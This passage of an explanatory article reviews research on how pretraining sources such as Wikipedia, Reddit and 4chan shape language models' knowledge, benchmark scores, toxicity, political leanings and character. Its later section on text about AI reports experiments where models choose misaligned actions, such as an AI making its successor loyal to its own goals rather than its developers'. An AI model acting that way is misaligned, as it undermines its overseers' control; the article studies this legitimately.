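The model learned the documents' facts best when it never trained on the documents, although this made it worse at completing sentences based on the documents' wording. Blog posts, textbook chapters and forum questions worked about equally well. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, gained little from them. Lee and colleagues got similar results with explanations written by people, but for only two documents.

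Reddit could therefore help a model learn facts from Wikipedia even if it adds no new facts. A thread in which users explain an article to each other gives the model the same facts in another form, which may help more than another copy of the article. However, the thread may not be faithful to the article, whereas the rewritten versions were fairly faithful to the originals.

### How many facts fit in a model

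A model can also store only a limited amount of information. In Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li measured this limit, again with invented biographies. They drew each person's details at random, so the information in a biography is easy to calculate. The birth date takes $\log_2 67{,}200$, or 16.0 bits. The birth city (one of 200) takes 7.6 bits, the university (300) 8.2, the subject studied (100) 6.6, the employer (263) 8.0 and the pronoun 1. The total is about 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name.

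Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of many sizes on up to 20 million biographies and calculated from each model's predictions how many bits it must have stored. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, almost regardless of their design. When each fact appeared 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. Twenty million biographies contain roughly a billion bits, enough to fill a 500-million-parameter model at 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a 7-billion-parameter model could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li believe is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain.

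That comparison depends on a guess about how much information an average page contains. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate that models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. It also cites an estimate that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database, would take around a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Estimates of how many real facts a given model can hold therefore differ widely.

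Allen-Zhu and Li then made the useful biographies only an eighth of the training text. The other seven eighths were "junk": biographies drawn from 100 million other people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. This is how much less the models stored about the useful people, compared with 100 appearances and no junk:

| Appearances of each useful fact | Reduction in stored knowledge |
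|---|---|
| 100 | 20 times |
| 300 | 3 times |
| 600 | 1.5 times |
| 1,000 | 1.3 times |
| 100, with a label on useful text | 2 times |
| 300, with a label on useful text | none |

The label was a special token at the start of every useful document. Allen-Zhu and Li compare it to putting "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph. The model could learn from training alone that the label marked useful text, because only the facts after the label came up again. Repeated junk about only 1,000 people did no harm, even without a label.

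The twentyfold loss is probably larger than it would be with real text. The junk had the same form as the useful biographies, so without a label a model could tell them apart only by the names. A real Wikipedia article's style indicates its source, so a label would add less. Real facts also overlap, so learning one makes others easier to learn, whereas the experiment's facts were independent by design. The experiment shows that surrounding text can stop a model from learning a fact, but its figures don't apply to Wikipedia and Reddit.

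### Shares too small to learn from

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed similar biographies with ordinary educational web pages and found a sharp threshold in the share of biographies needed for a model to learn them. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of the biographies when they made up 30% of the text, but about 80% of their facts when they made up 40%. Longer training hardly helped below the threshold. When biographies made up 20% of the text, a 70-million-parameter model still knew almost nothing about them after each had appeared about 3,000 times.

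Their explanation is that small sources lose out when parameters are scarce, and they calculate where the cutoff lies. Suppose the biographies make up a share $r$ of the text, and each fact has frequency $p$ within that share. Storing one more bit about a fact lowers the average loss by $rp$. If the lowest possible loss on the web pages for a model of capacity $M$ is $C + A M^{-\alpha}$, spending that bit on them instead lowers the average loss by

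$$(1-r)\,\frac{\alpha A}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

A model that minimizes its loss stores the fact only if $rp$ is larger than this. Small models can still reduce their loss a lot by learning more from the web pages, so they don't store the biographies, even when they could fit them all. As $M$ grows, learning more from the web pages reduces the loss by less, and rarer facts become worth storing. For small $r$, the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact is proportional to $1/M^{\alpha+1}$.

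Gu and colleagues measured an exponent of 1.15, which roughly agrees with the theory's prediction of 1.28 and means that a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. They also tested three families of public models on questions about subjects with Wikipedia articles, using page views as a stand-in for frequency. Larger models again knew about less popular subjects.

An experiment with a small model can be misleading about what larger models learn from Wikipedia. Wikipedia made up less than 0.1% of OLMo 2's training tokens, so a small model may learn almost none of the facts that appear only there, while a much larger model trained on the same mixture learns many of them. Articles vary so much that there is unlikely to be a single threshold at which models start to learn from all of them.

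The threshold also means that a model can learn more facts from less text. When Gu and colleagues discarded half of a set of Wikipedia biographies but kept the set at 10% of the training data, a model learned four times as many facts, because each remaining biography appeared twice as often. Adding short summaries of each person's name, birth date and occupation increased the number of facts learned 20-fold.

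### Facts with many copies and facts with few

Most well-known facts in Wikipedia also appear elsewhere. Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by the number of matching documents in Wikipedia and in four other corpora. The rank correlations were between 0.87 and 0.91, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. Facts that come up often in Wikipedia therefore also come up often on the web. (Some of the other corpora contain Wikipedia pages, which accounts for part of the agreement.)

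Some facts appear a huge number of times in training text. As an illustration, Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that one pass through Wikipedia might present the capital of the United States 1,000 times, and one pass through Common Crawl a million times. In that case, removing Wikipedia would remove 0.1% of the appearances. Even removing half of them might have little effect. BLOOM's accuracy rose by about 10 points for each tenfold increase in relevant documents, so if the added documents caused all of that rise, halving their number would lower accuracy by about 3 points.

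Wikipedia and sites that copy it may be the only places that describe obscure subjects, such as a minor river or a forgotten politician. Removing Wikipedia could therefore remove most of a corpus's information about them. But models are also least likely to learn these facts, unless developers repeat Wikipedia several times in the training data or the model is very large.

Much of what people share on Reddit appears only once. Suppose one user writes that holding down two buttons clears an error code on a particular washing machine. If nobody repeats it, the model sees the trick once, in one wording, and the experiments above suggest it probably won't learn it. If fifty owners describe the trick in their own words while answering other owners' questions, the model gets repetition, varied wording and a question-and-answer form. Without Reddit, it might get none of these. Length and vote filters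 like Dolma's can also remove some of the repetition.

A trivia test would probably not detect the loss. Most of the questions Kandpal and colleagues used had between 100 and 100,000 matching documents in The Pile, and few trivia questions are about things like washing machine error codes.

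## What adding or removing a source does to test results

Researchers usually measure what a source contributes by leaving it out, training a new model and comparing test scores. In 2023, Longpre and colleagues did this for nine groups of sources in The Pile. They trained 28 models in all, each with 1.5 billion parameters, and used most of the models outside this comparison to test filters or the age of the text.

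### Leaving out one source at a time

Every model trained for the same number of steps, on roughly 185 billion tokens. To teach the models how to answer questions, the researchers then trained each one on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with answers from Wikipedia. Finally they tested the models on 27 sets of questions. The table gives the change from a model trained on the whole Pile, apparently in percent:

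| Group removed | Share of the text (%) | Wikipedia-based questions | Web-based questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social | 1 | −0.8 | −3.7 | +0.4 |
| Wikipedia | 2 | −1.3 | −5.3 | −0.3 |
| Books | 7 | −3.5 | −6.3 | −2.7 |
| OpenWebText2 | 7 | −2.0 | −4.1 | −1.4 |
| Legal | 9 | −2.7 | −2.9 | −0.6 |
| Academic | 13 | −0.3 | −2.5 | +0.2 |
| Biomedical | 15 | −0.3 | −3.0 | −1.2 |
| Code and maths | 19 | −0.5 | −3.1 | −0.1 |
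| Common Crawl | 27 | −3.2 | −6.2 | −4.8 |

Removing Wikipedia barely changed the overall average. It lowered scores on Wikipedia-based questions by 1.3, but removing books, legal text or Common Crawl lowered them by more. Longpre and colleagues suggest that large, varied sources cover so many topics that they make up for a missing specialist source. Common Crawl also contains copies of Wikipedia pages, so some Wikipedia articles probably remained in the training data.

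The "social" group consists of film and video subtitles, chat logs, company emails, European Parliament proceedings and posts from Hacker News, a technology forum. It contains no Reddit text. The only group connected to Reddit is OpenWebText2, whose pages came from links in upvoted Reddit posts. Removing it lowered test results by 1.4, more than removing the larger collections of legal text, academic text or code did. This is evidence about the pages Reddit users recommend, not about their comments.

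The researchers trained only one model for each row, and several results look like noise. The model trained without books scored 1.0 higher on questions about books, and the model trained without academic text scored 2.2 higher on academic questions. Removing Wikipedia lowered scores on the Wikipedia-based tests but raised them by 7.2 on altered versions of three of those tests. All nine removals, even the removal of 1% of the text, lowered scores on web-based questions, as would happen if the comparison model had scored high on them by chance. The overall changes of −0.3 and +0.4 are therefore too small to distinguish from zero. The result for Common Crawl is more reliable, because removing it lowered scores in all seven categories of questions.

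The extra training could also hide a loss from leaving out Wikipedia, because even the model pretrained without it was trained for 50,000 steps on questions about Wikipedia articles. Many of the tests supply a passage that contains the answer, so they measure reading comprehension more than stored knowledge.

### Why removing a small source has a small effect

When the amount of training is fixed, removing one source means training more on all the others. Let $w_i$ be a source's share of the mixture, and let $g_i$ be how fast the score rises as that share grows. If the other sources expand in proportion, the change in the score is roughly

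$$\Delta_i \approx -\,w_i\,\big(g_i-\bar g_{-i}\big)$$

where $\bar g_{-i}$ is the average $g$ of the other sources, weighted by their shares. (The approximation works best for small sources.) A result of zero therefore means that the source was about as useful as the text that replaced it, which is quite different from being useless.

Dividing each change by the share removed makes small and large sources easier to compare. The loss per percentage point of text removed is 0.14 for Wikipedia, 0.18 for Common Crawl, 0.20 for OpenWebText2 and 0.39 for books. By this measure Wikipedia was nearly as valuable as Common Crawl, although an error of 0.3 in its score would reduce its figure to zero or double it.

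The formula also explains why removing a small source from a good mixture tends to look harmless. If one source had a higher $g$ than another, developers could raise the score by using more of the first and less of the second. The best mixture can't be improved this way, so all its sources have the same $g$, and removing a small one has almost no effect on the score.

### Toxic output without Wikipedia

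Longpre and colleagues also measured how often the models wrote toxic text, before the training on questions. Each model continued a large set of prompts, 25 or 50 times each, and Perspective, a program trained on comments from online forums, rated the results. Removing Wikipedia raised the toxicity score by 4.2, the largest increase for any group. This figure appears to be an average of percentage changes in three measures, and most of it comes from one of them:

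| Measure (%) | Whole Pile | Without Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts with at least one toxic continuation | 45.4 | 49.4 |
| Toxic prompts with at least one toxic continuation | 88.9 | 89.0 |
| Toxic continuations of prompts about gender, race or religion | 4.6 | 4.8 |

Wikipedia text has about half the profanity of The Pile as a whole. But since it makes up only 2% of the text, removing it raises the average level of profanity in the remaining text by just 1%. Either Wikipedia has an influence out of proportion to its size, or the result is partly due to chance. The measurements vary a lot. On the third measure, the study reports 3.9% in one place and 3.4% in another for a model trained on unfiltered C4, a bigger difference than removing Wikipedia made.

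Removing books lowered the toxicity score by 6.2, and removing OpenWebText2 lowered it by 5.2. Removing individual toxic documents worked better than dropping whole sources. When the researchers removed the most toxic 2.6% of The Pile, the score fell by 9.2, more than it did when they removed any of the nine groups. Removing the most toxic 9.2% lowered it by 18.1. The filter had somewhat of an advantage in these comparisons, because Perspective both chose the documents and rated the output. The models trained on filtered data also became slightly worse at recognizing toxic text. Still, a developer worried about abusive comments on Reddit would probably do better to filter them than to drop the whole site.

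### Making a model forget a source

Training again without a source is too expensive for most large models. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models*, tried to remove sources from a finished model instead, the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. Their method is a form of machine unlearning:

1. Take text from the chosen source and adjust the parameters to make the model predict it worse, the reverse of ordinary training.
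2. Whenever the model gets worse at predicting other text, train it on samples of other text until it recovers.
3. Stop when the model predicts the source as badly as the original model predicted a scrambled version of it.

Zhao and colleagues made a language model unlearn each of 48 sets of text separately, including Wikipedia but not Reddit, and gave each resulting model 31 tests. Unlearning books or certain collections of computer code affected the widest range of abilities. Unlearning Wikipedia had very little effect on advanced maths. The researchers suggest that Wikipedia may matter more for handling several languages, since its language editions cover many of the same subjects.

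However, unlearning a source differs from never having trained on it, because unlearning stops only when the model predicts the source no better than scrambled text. By then, the model has probably lost more than it learned from that source. GPT-2 predicted Wikipedia articles well without training on Wikipedia, and it would surely have done much worse on the same words in a jumbled order.

The damage also spreads to related text. After the model unlearned Wikipedia's mathematics articles, its perplexity rose from 5.6 to 28.1 on those articles, from 5.5 to 10.6 on physics articles, and from 5.4 to 6.1 on history articles. Physics articles use a lot of mathematics, so some loss on them is natural, but a model trained without the mathematics articles could still have learned that mathematics from the physics articles.

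The results for reading comprehension are harder to interpret. Unlearning any one of 17 kinds of programming puzzle lowered the score on a reading test from 40.4 to between 28.7 and 33.1, while the score on MMLU's exam questions fell by less than a point. Zhao and colleagues conclude from results like these that code helps models understand text. But the procedure may harm performance on this test whatever the model unlearns. Unlearning a random sample of text would help decide between these explanations.

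### Training a finished model further on one source

Researchers can also add a source to a model that has already been trained. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FLEXOLMO*, started with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens of web text. They made seven copies and trained each on another 50 billion tokens from a single source. These are the scores, out of 100, for the original and five of the copies:

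| Further training on | MMLU | Nine other multiple-choice tests | Five tests with written answers | Continuing a poem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.9 | 68.7 | 58.8 | 47.8 |
| Reddit | 56.1 | 64.7 | 36.5 | 8.6 |
| Educational text | 56.5 | 64.3 | 52.1 | 51.8 |
| News | 36.4 | 46.5 | 48.6 | 26.9 |
| Academic papers | 33.8 | 41.0 | 45.2 | 23.0 |
| Creative writing | 31.5 | 42.7 | 43.9 | 67.5 |

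It looks as if Reddit preserves exam knowledge far better than news or academic papers do, but ruins a model's writing. But the Reddit copy did not train on ordinary Reddit text. An appendix explains how Shi and colleagues prepared it:

1. They paired each submission with its highest-scoring direct reply, and removed duplicates, adult content and posts by likely bots.
2. They searched these pairs using queries based on MMLU's own test questions, and kept only the 151 subreddits that came up most often.
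3. They had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, turn the remaining text into academic multiple-choice questions, in seven formats inspired by MMLU.

This produced 9.9 billion tokens, so the copy went through the questions about five times. It probably kept its MMLU score because its training text was so similar to MMLU. The same training would explain the poems, since a model trained on billions of tokens of multiple-choice questions may no longer continue a verse with more verse. The news and academic copies, which trained on ordinary prose, may have lost some of their ability to handle the multiple-choice format. The academic copy had clearly kept its knowledge of science, because its score on questions about scientific papers rose from 48.1 to 52.0 even as its MMLU score fell sharply.

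Shi and colleagues also compared the questions with the Reddit text they came from. They took another 7-billion-parameter model, trained on 2 trillion tokens, and finished its training on an equal mixture of web pages and Reddit. The model scored 62% on MMLU with the original posts from the 151 subreddits and 66% with the rewritten questions. Its average on nine other tests rose from 74% to 76%. This is one of the few experiments to change the form of Reddit text while keeping roughly the same content, although GPT-4o mini may have corrected or added facts. They didn't finish a version on web pages alone, so the benefit of including Reddit remains unknown, and they didn't train one with Wikipedia for comparison.

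How developers lay out the posts also affects test results. The Dolma team found that models trained on separate Reddit comments did better on tests than models trained on whole threads. Results for one version of the Reddit data may therefore be a poor guide to results for another.

Training on a single source seems to do harm that combining sources avoids. In their main experiment, Shi and colleagues trained a separate module on each source and joined the modules to the original model, which then used a few of them for each token. The combined model scored 60.4 on MMLU, 59.8 on the tests with written answers and 62.2 on poems, all higher than the original model's scores. This design also lets researchers remove a source without retraining. Removing the news module made the model worse at continuing news stories but changed little on other tests.

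### Training from scratch on Reddit

In *SMILE*, Bashlovkina, Matthews and colleagues (2023) trained small models, with 220 million parameters, to fill in missing stretches of text. One model was trained only on Reddit posts as users had written them, one only on Twitter, one only on Facebook and one on a mixture of social media. A fifth was trained on C4, which contains hardly any Reddit text.

The researchers then trained each model on examples of the tasks it would face. There were two Reddit tasks, writing a title for a user's story and labelling the emotions in a comment. GLUE and SuperGLUE are collections of general language tests:

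| Pretraining text | Reddit tasks | Twitter tasks | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 40.1 | 66.8 | 84.1 | 62.4 |
| Twitter | 39.9 | 68.1 | 82.1 | 57.6 |
| Facebook | 40.4 | 66.2 | 80.1 | 59.9 |
| Social media mixture | 40.4 | 67.7 | 82.8 | 59.9 |
| C4 | 39.9 | 62.3 | 83.8 | 62.6 |

All five models scored almost the same on the Reddit tasks, and the Reddit model was not the best. Repeating just the last stage of training produced a standard deviation of about 0.25 in the average score on the two tasks, so gaps of 0.4 between models could easily be chance. Training on examples may also have made up for differences in pretraining.

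Reddit text made a much bigger difference on the Twitter tasks, where the Reddit model scored 4.5 points more than the C4 model and only 1.3 less than the Twitter model. Training on informal text from one site seems to help a model handle informal text from another. The Reddit model also did about as well as the C4 model on GLUE and SuperGLUE, while the Twitter and Facebook models did worse on both. This may be because Reddit posts are more like ordinary prose than tweets are.

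Combining web text (C4) with social media worked better than using either alone. Across all 11 social media tasks, the average score was 62.4 for a model trained on C4, 66.1 for one trained on social media, and 66.6 for one trained on 20% C4 and 80% social media. With equal amounts of each, training on C4 first and social media second gave an average of 66.6, compared with 66.0 when the two were mixed throughout.

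### Skills that almost any text improves

The choice of source may hardly matter for some skills. Madasu and Srivastava (2022), in *What do Large Language Models Learn beyond Language?*, pretrained small models on three different collections: short sentences written for a test of logical inference, Amazon reviews of films and television, and five-sentence children's stories. They trained each model on six tasks unrelated to these texts, such as recognizing palindromes and finding the median of a list of numbers.

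After 10,000 examples of each task, models of a type called DeBERTa averaged 87% with the inference sentences, 86% with the reviews and 85% with the stories. A model with no pretraining averaged 78%. Shuffling the words of the reviews did no harm, and raised the average to 90%. Even random words, drawn with the frequencies typical of natural language, gave 87%. (BERT models also benefited from pretraining, but the published table for them repeats several columns of figures, probably by mistake.)

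Children's stories don't explain palindromes, so the benefit must come from something more general. Madasu and Srivastava can't rule out that pretraining merely gives a model better starting values for its parameters. Their models were also small and learned each task from thousands of examples, so the results are weak evidence about what a large model can do when simply asked. But if almost any text improves the score on a test, that test is a poor way to compare Wikipedia with Reddit.

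### Choosing a mixture from small runs

Leaving a source out compares only two shares of the training data, the source's usual share and zero. Developers need to know how much of each source to use, but training a full-size model on each of many mixtures takes too much computation. A common method, which Wettig and colleagues used for topics and formats, uses small models' results on chosen tests to predict the best mixture for a larger model. The prediction accounts only for what those tests measure. If they are all exam questions, it will not reflect whether a source makes a model better at comforting people.

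A method that takes less computation is to finish training a partly trained model with a large dose of the new text, as Shi and colleagues did with Reddit. This measures how much the text helps at the end of training. It could help more or less if the model trained on it throughout, since order affected the results of Bashlovkina and colleagues' experiment.

Both methods save money by testing on a smaller scale, so they depend on small experiments ranking corpora in the same order as large ones. *DataDecide* tested this by using models of 150 million parameters to predict which corpus in each pair, from a set of 25, would be better at a billion parameters. The predictions were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Extrapolating from several small sizes was no more efficient than using a single size. On some tests, measuring the probability that a small model gave to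 the right answer improved the predictions, because small models often choose answers no better than chance.

A billion parameters is still small, and some effects of training text appear only in larger models, so tests on small models can miss them. Longpre and colleagues trained models on versions of C4 collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, then tested them on news, tweets and scientific papers from different years. For models of 1.5 billion parameters, each year between the corpus and the test lowered scores by about 0.4 points on average, even after further training on text from the same period as the test. For models of 20 million parameters, the drop was only 0.08 points per year, and there was almost no correlation between the age gap and the score.

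Tests on small models may also understate Wikipedia's value, because Gu and colleagues found that small models learn few facts from a source that makes up a tiny share of the mixture. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, larger models did better with less strict filtering, so a filter chosen using small models could discard text that would help a larger one.

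## How training text shapes opinions, tone and character

A model's opinions, tone and character are ways it behaves by default, and a change in the training text can alter them without changing what the model can do when asked. In *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), further training meant to reduce toxic language made models write less of it unprompted, but they could still produce it in response to prompts.

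There is a good argument that pretraining sources hardly affect the dispositions of a finished assistant. A base model can imitate a huge range of writers, and adding or removing Reddit only changes how common some of them are in its training text. Post-training then gives the model many conversations in the voice its developers want and rewards it for staying in that voice. If this works, the assistant will be polite even if its pretraining text was full of insults.

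The argument is weakened by the fact that post-training examples cover only some of the situations an assistant will face. In the others, pretraining is a likely source of its behaviour. But the argument can be tested. If it is right, base models trained on different text should behave almost identically after the same post-training.

### Political opinions from Reddit and news

The closest test of Reddit's effect on opinions is a study of base models by Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They further trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that fills in blanked-out words, on six corpora of similar size: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news sites, and the same three from Reddit. Non-political subreddits served as the Reddit centre. The researchers used a classifier to remove text that looked hateful, to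 avoid creating hateful models.

The researchers measured opinions with the political compass test, in which respondents agree or disagree with 62 statements, such as one saying that a mother's first duty is to be a homemaker. The answers give a social score and an economic score, each between −10 and 10, with lower numbers meaning more liberal or left-wing. For RoBERTa, the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to words like "agree" and "disagree" for filling the gap in "I ___ with this statement". GPT-2 wrote replies, and another model classified whether they agreed or disagreed with the statements.

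The models generally shifted toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on. The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit text, which took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most of the other shifts were small, and training for longer on more partisan text didn't push the scores to the extremes.

On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60, while news text changed it by 0.64. News changed the economic score more, by 0.90 compared with 0.61 for Reddit. Feng and colleagues suggest that political arguments on social media are mostly about social issues, while news covers more economics. If so, the topic explains the difference better than the site does. Text from after January 2017, when Donald Trump became US president, also left most of the models further from the centre than earlier text did.

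The study also compared existing models and found BERT and its relatives more socially conservative than the GPT models. The researchers suggest that this comes from the older books in BERT's corpus. But three quarters of BERT's training mixture was Wikipedia, which could also explain the difference, as could the different designs of the two families. The experiment with further training is better evidence because it starts from the same model each time.

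To find out whether the leanings had practical effects, Feng and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and misinformation. These are the scores of the two Reddit versions on hate speech against different groups:

| Target of the hate speech | Left-leaning Reddit | Right-leaning Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.8 | 88.0 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.0 | 88.4 |
| Women | 87.4 | 86.0 |
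| Christians | 87.7 | 87.7 |
| Men | 86.2 | 83.7 |
| White people | 85.1 | 86.9 |

The researchers conclude that left-leaning models are better at spotting hate speech against minorities, while right-leaning models are better at spotting it against dominant groups such as men and white people. The Reddit figures support this conclusion for white people but not for men. When detecting misinformation, models were stricter with outlets of the opposite leaning. Overall accuracy on misinformation fell from 88.8% to 86.0% with right-leaning Reddit text and to 87.8% with left-leaning Reddit text.

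Partisan text from Reddit can shift a model's answers to political questions, sometimes by a lot, but it is less clear how well those answers reflect opinions. Critics of the political compass object to its vague statements and unclear scoring, and a preference for "agree" over "disagree" in one blank is a limited kind of opinion. The retrained models were also small 2019 models that were never made into assistants, so the experiment can't show whether a chatbot would keep the political leaning.

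### Short, popular posts

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, started with finished assistants instead. They trained four of them further on posts from Twitter. One set of posts, which they call junk, had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts and replies. The control set had more than 100 tokens and no reactions at all. Each set contained about 1.2 million tokens. Afterwards, every model trained on 5,000 example instructions with responses, to restore its ability to act as an assistant. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta, with the first column showing the model after the example instructions alone:

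| Measure (0 to 100) | No posts | Control posts | Junk posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, with written reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 |
| Using information from long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 |
| Risk of following harmful instructions | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 |
| Psychopathy, on a personality test | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |

The psychopathy score is the most striking figure and probably the least reliable. Training on the control posts, which were long and unpopular, raised the score about half as much as training on junk did. With equal amounts of junk and control posts, the score was 29.4, lower than with no junk. The personality test consists of multiple-choice questions about concrete situations, and a model's answers seem to change a lot after any training of this kind.

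The decline in reasoning is more convincing, because the score fell steadily as the share of junk rose. Most often, the model failed by answering without reasoning first, which it seems to have learned from very short texts. Even after training on 50,000 example instructions, its score was still about 17 points below the original model's.

When Xing and colleagues selected posts only by popularity, the junk model scored 16.6 points below the control model on the science questions, compared with 10.0 points below when they selected only by length. This raises doubts about treating votes as a sign of quality, as OpenAI did with Reddit links for GPT-2. But 500 reactions on Twitter is a very different standard from 3 karma on Reddit, and the researchers leave open whether posts from other platforms would have the same effect.

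The posts also have an unusually large influence in this experiment because they come near the very end of training. The same 1.2 million tokens could have no visible effect in a corpus of a trillion tokens. So the results are evidence that updating a finished model on social media is risky, but much weaker evidence that including it in pretraining is.

### Toxic text that makes toxicity easier to remove

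In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained billion-parameter models on the filtered web corpus C4, adding different amounts of 4chan text, from 0% to 25% of the total. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and trained two models on each mixture, using different random seeds.

Adding 4chan made the base models more toxic. The researchers gave them prompts from Toxigen, a collection of harmless and hateful statements, many about minority groups, and used the Perspective program to score the toxicity of their continuations from 0 to 100. The score was 41.4 without 4chan and 49.5 when 4chan made up 10% of the training text.

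They then tried to reduce the toxicity by steering. This method finds a direction in a model's internal activity that separates toxic text from harmless text, and pushes the activity away from the toxic side while the model writes. Weak steering lowered the toxicity score to 36.3 for the model trained without 4chan and to 16.3 for the 10% model, with almost the same loss on ordinary text for the 10% model (2.65 against 2.63). Strong steering lowered the 10% model's score to 2.6 but raised its loss to 3.23, so its writing was clearly less fluent.

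Li and colleagues explain this by how a model represents a rare concept. A model has more concepts than it has dimensions to represent them in, so their directions overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, with length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

Pushing against a highly entangled direction also disturbs other concepts. In a toy model with 12 features and 4 dimensions, a rare feature's entanglement fell towards the average as the feature became more common in the training data. A model trained on very little toxic text may therefore have a concept of toxicity that is entangled with other concepts and hard to suppress without side effects.

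Results from the larger models partly support this. When 4chan made up 25% of a model's training data, simple classifiers that read its internal activity recognized toxic text only about one percentage point more accurately on average. But more of the model's components became very good at recognizing toxic text, and steering uses only the best ones.

When toxic text made up more than 10% of the training data, the steered models became more toxic again, though the best share could well be different for a larger model. Longpre and colleagues found that filtering a corpus for quality, not toxicity, had the unintended effect of making models write more toxic text. Their finding that toxicity rose slightly without Wikipedia also came from models with no post-training, so it is a poor guide to how an assistant would behave.

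### Text about AI systems

An assistant has to play the part of an AI, a character its training text already describes. Science fiction, news and forum threads often discuss AI systems and portray many of them as deceitful or bent on survival. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on such text makes a model more likely to choose similar actions.

Researchers trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One used an ordinary web corpus. For another, they removed text about AI using a list of blocked terms, which flagged 9.3% of the main pretraining text, and replaced it with other pages. The remaining two used the ordinary corpus plus about 1% of synthetic documents in which AI systems face a difficult choice, behaving badly in one model's set and well in the other's. The synthetic documents were written as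 news articles, research papers, stories and textbook chapters.

The test consisted of scenarios with two possible actions. In one of them, an AI system is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the system's own. Choosing its own goals counts as misaligned, meaning that the action goes against what the people responsible for the system intend. The researchers generated synthetic documents for 2,671 of the scenarios, around 2,800 in each direction per scenario, and kept 1,503 others out of the training data. Before post-training, the models chose the misaligned action this often:

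| Training text | Scenarios covered by the documents (%) | Other scenarios (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51 | 40 |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9 | 6 |

Documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, which carried over to scenarios the documents didn't cover. Documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate by 6 points on the covered scenarios and not at all on the others, perhaps because the web already contains many such stories. Removing text about AI helped less than adding examples of good behavior.

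It is unclear whether this measures character or knowledge. The prompts tell the model that it is an AI assistant, and a base model then predicts what an AI assistant would do. If the model has trained on a few million documents in which AI systems behave well, the right prediction is that the assistant will behave well too. The difference may not matter much for a model that will act as an AI assistant, because it will do what it predicts an assistant would do. But the result depends on the prompt eliciting that prediction, and a task that doesn't resemble the documents might not elicit it.

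Tice and colleagues trained only one model on each corpus, because each run was expensive. The random seed could explain the 6-point rise, but not the drop from 45% to 9%. The documents also lowered average scores on general tests by 2 to 4 points. These results don't show whether Wikipedia and Reddit affect models differently, because the researchers filtered by subject, not by site. The filter would probably have caught both a forum thread about a murderous film robot and an encyclopedia article about the film.

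### A persona that appears only after post-training

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) put the desired character directly into the corpus. They use "persona" for the traits, values and style that stay the same across everything one speaker writes. A model predicts the rest of a text better if it can infer who is speaking, so pretraining pushes it to learn many personas.

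Their method has three steps:

1. Write a constitution, a list of 35 principles on subjects such as honesty, privacy and harm. Have another model comment on about 10% of the pretraining documents from the point of view of someone who holds these values. The comments are in the first person and average 53 tokens.
2. Insert each comment into its document after a special marker, and pretrain as usual. The comments make up only about 0.55% of the training tokens.
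3. Post-train the model on 300,000 conversations in which the assistant speaks in the same voice and follows the same marker.

The researchers compared this model with an ordinary one that had the same design, the same 500 billion tokens of pretraining and the same post-training, but no comments in its corpus. Both models had 3 billion parameters. One test gave them a scenario with four possible actions, only one of which followed the constitution.

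After pretraining, the model with the comments chose the right action 52.1% of the time and the ordinary model 49.3%. A gap that size would arise fairly often by chance ($p=0.23$). After post-training, the model with the comments scored 66.7% and the ordinary model 55.2%. On a separate set of dilemmas about risky AI behaviour, which neither stage of training had targeted, the gap grew from 2.8 points to 18.2. The test format changed between the two stages, so each model's improvement is hard to interpret, but the gaps between the models are informative.

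A trait can stay hidden in this way if the base model rarely speaks as the persona that has it. Using the same kind of weighted average as for sources, the model's prediction in a context $c$ is

$$p(x\mid c)=\sum_{\text{persona}}p(\text{persona}\mid c)\;p(x\mid c,\text{persona})$$

As an invented example, suppose one persona picks the right action 80% of the time and every other persona picks it 50% of the time. If that persona has a weight of 5% in the base model, the model picks the right action 51.5% of the time on average, which is hard to tell from 50%. If post-training raises the persona's weight to 60%, the average rises to 68%. Post-training can only select among the personas that pretraining supplied.

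Two further tests support this account. When the researchers post-trained the models on ordinary answers to the same questions, without the persona's voice, the advantage of the comments shrank, especially on the dilemmas about risky behaviour. They also removed every post-training example that cited a particular principle. The ordinary model never cited that principle, but the model pretrained with the comments still did, on average 21% as often as it did after full post-training. It could only have learned of the principle in pretraining.

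### What post-training did to the differences

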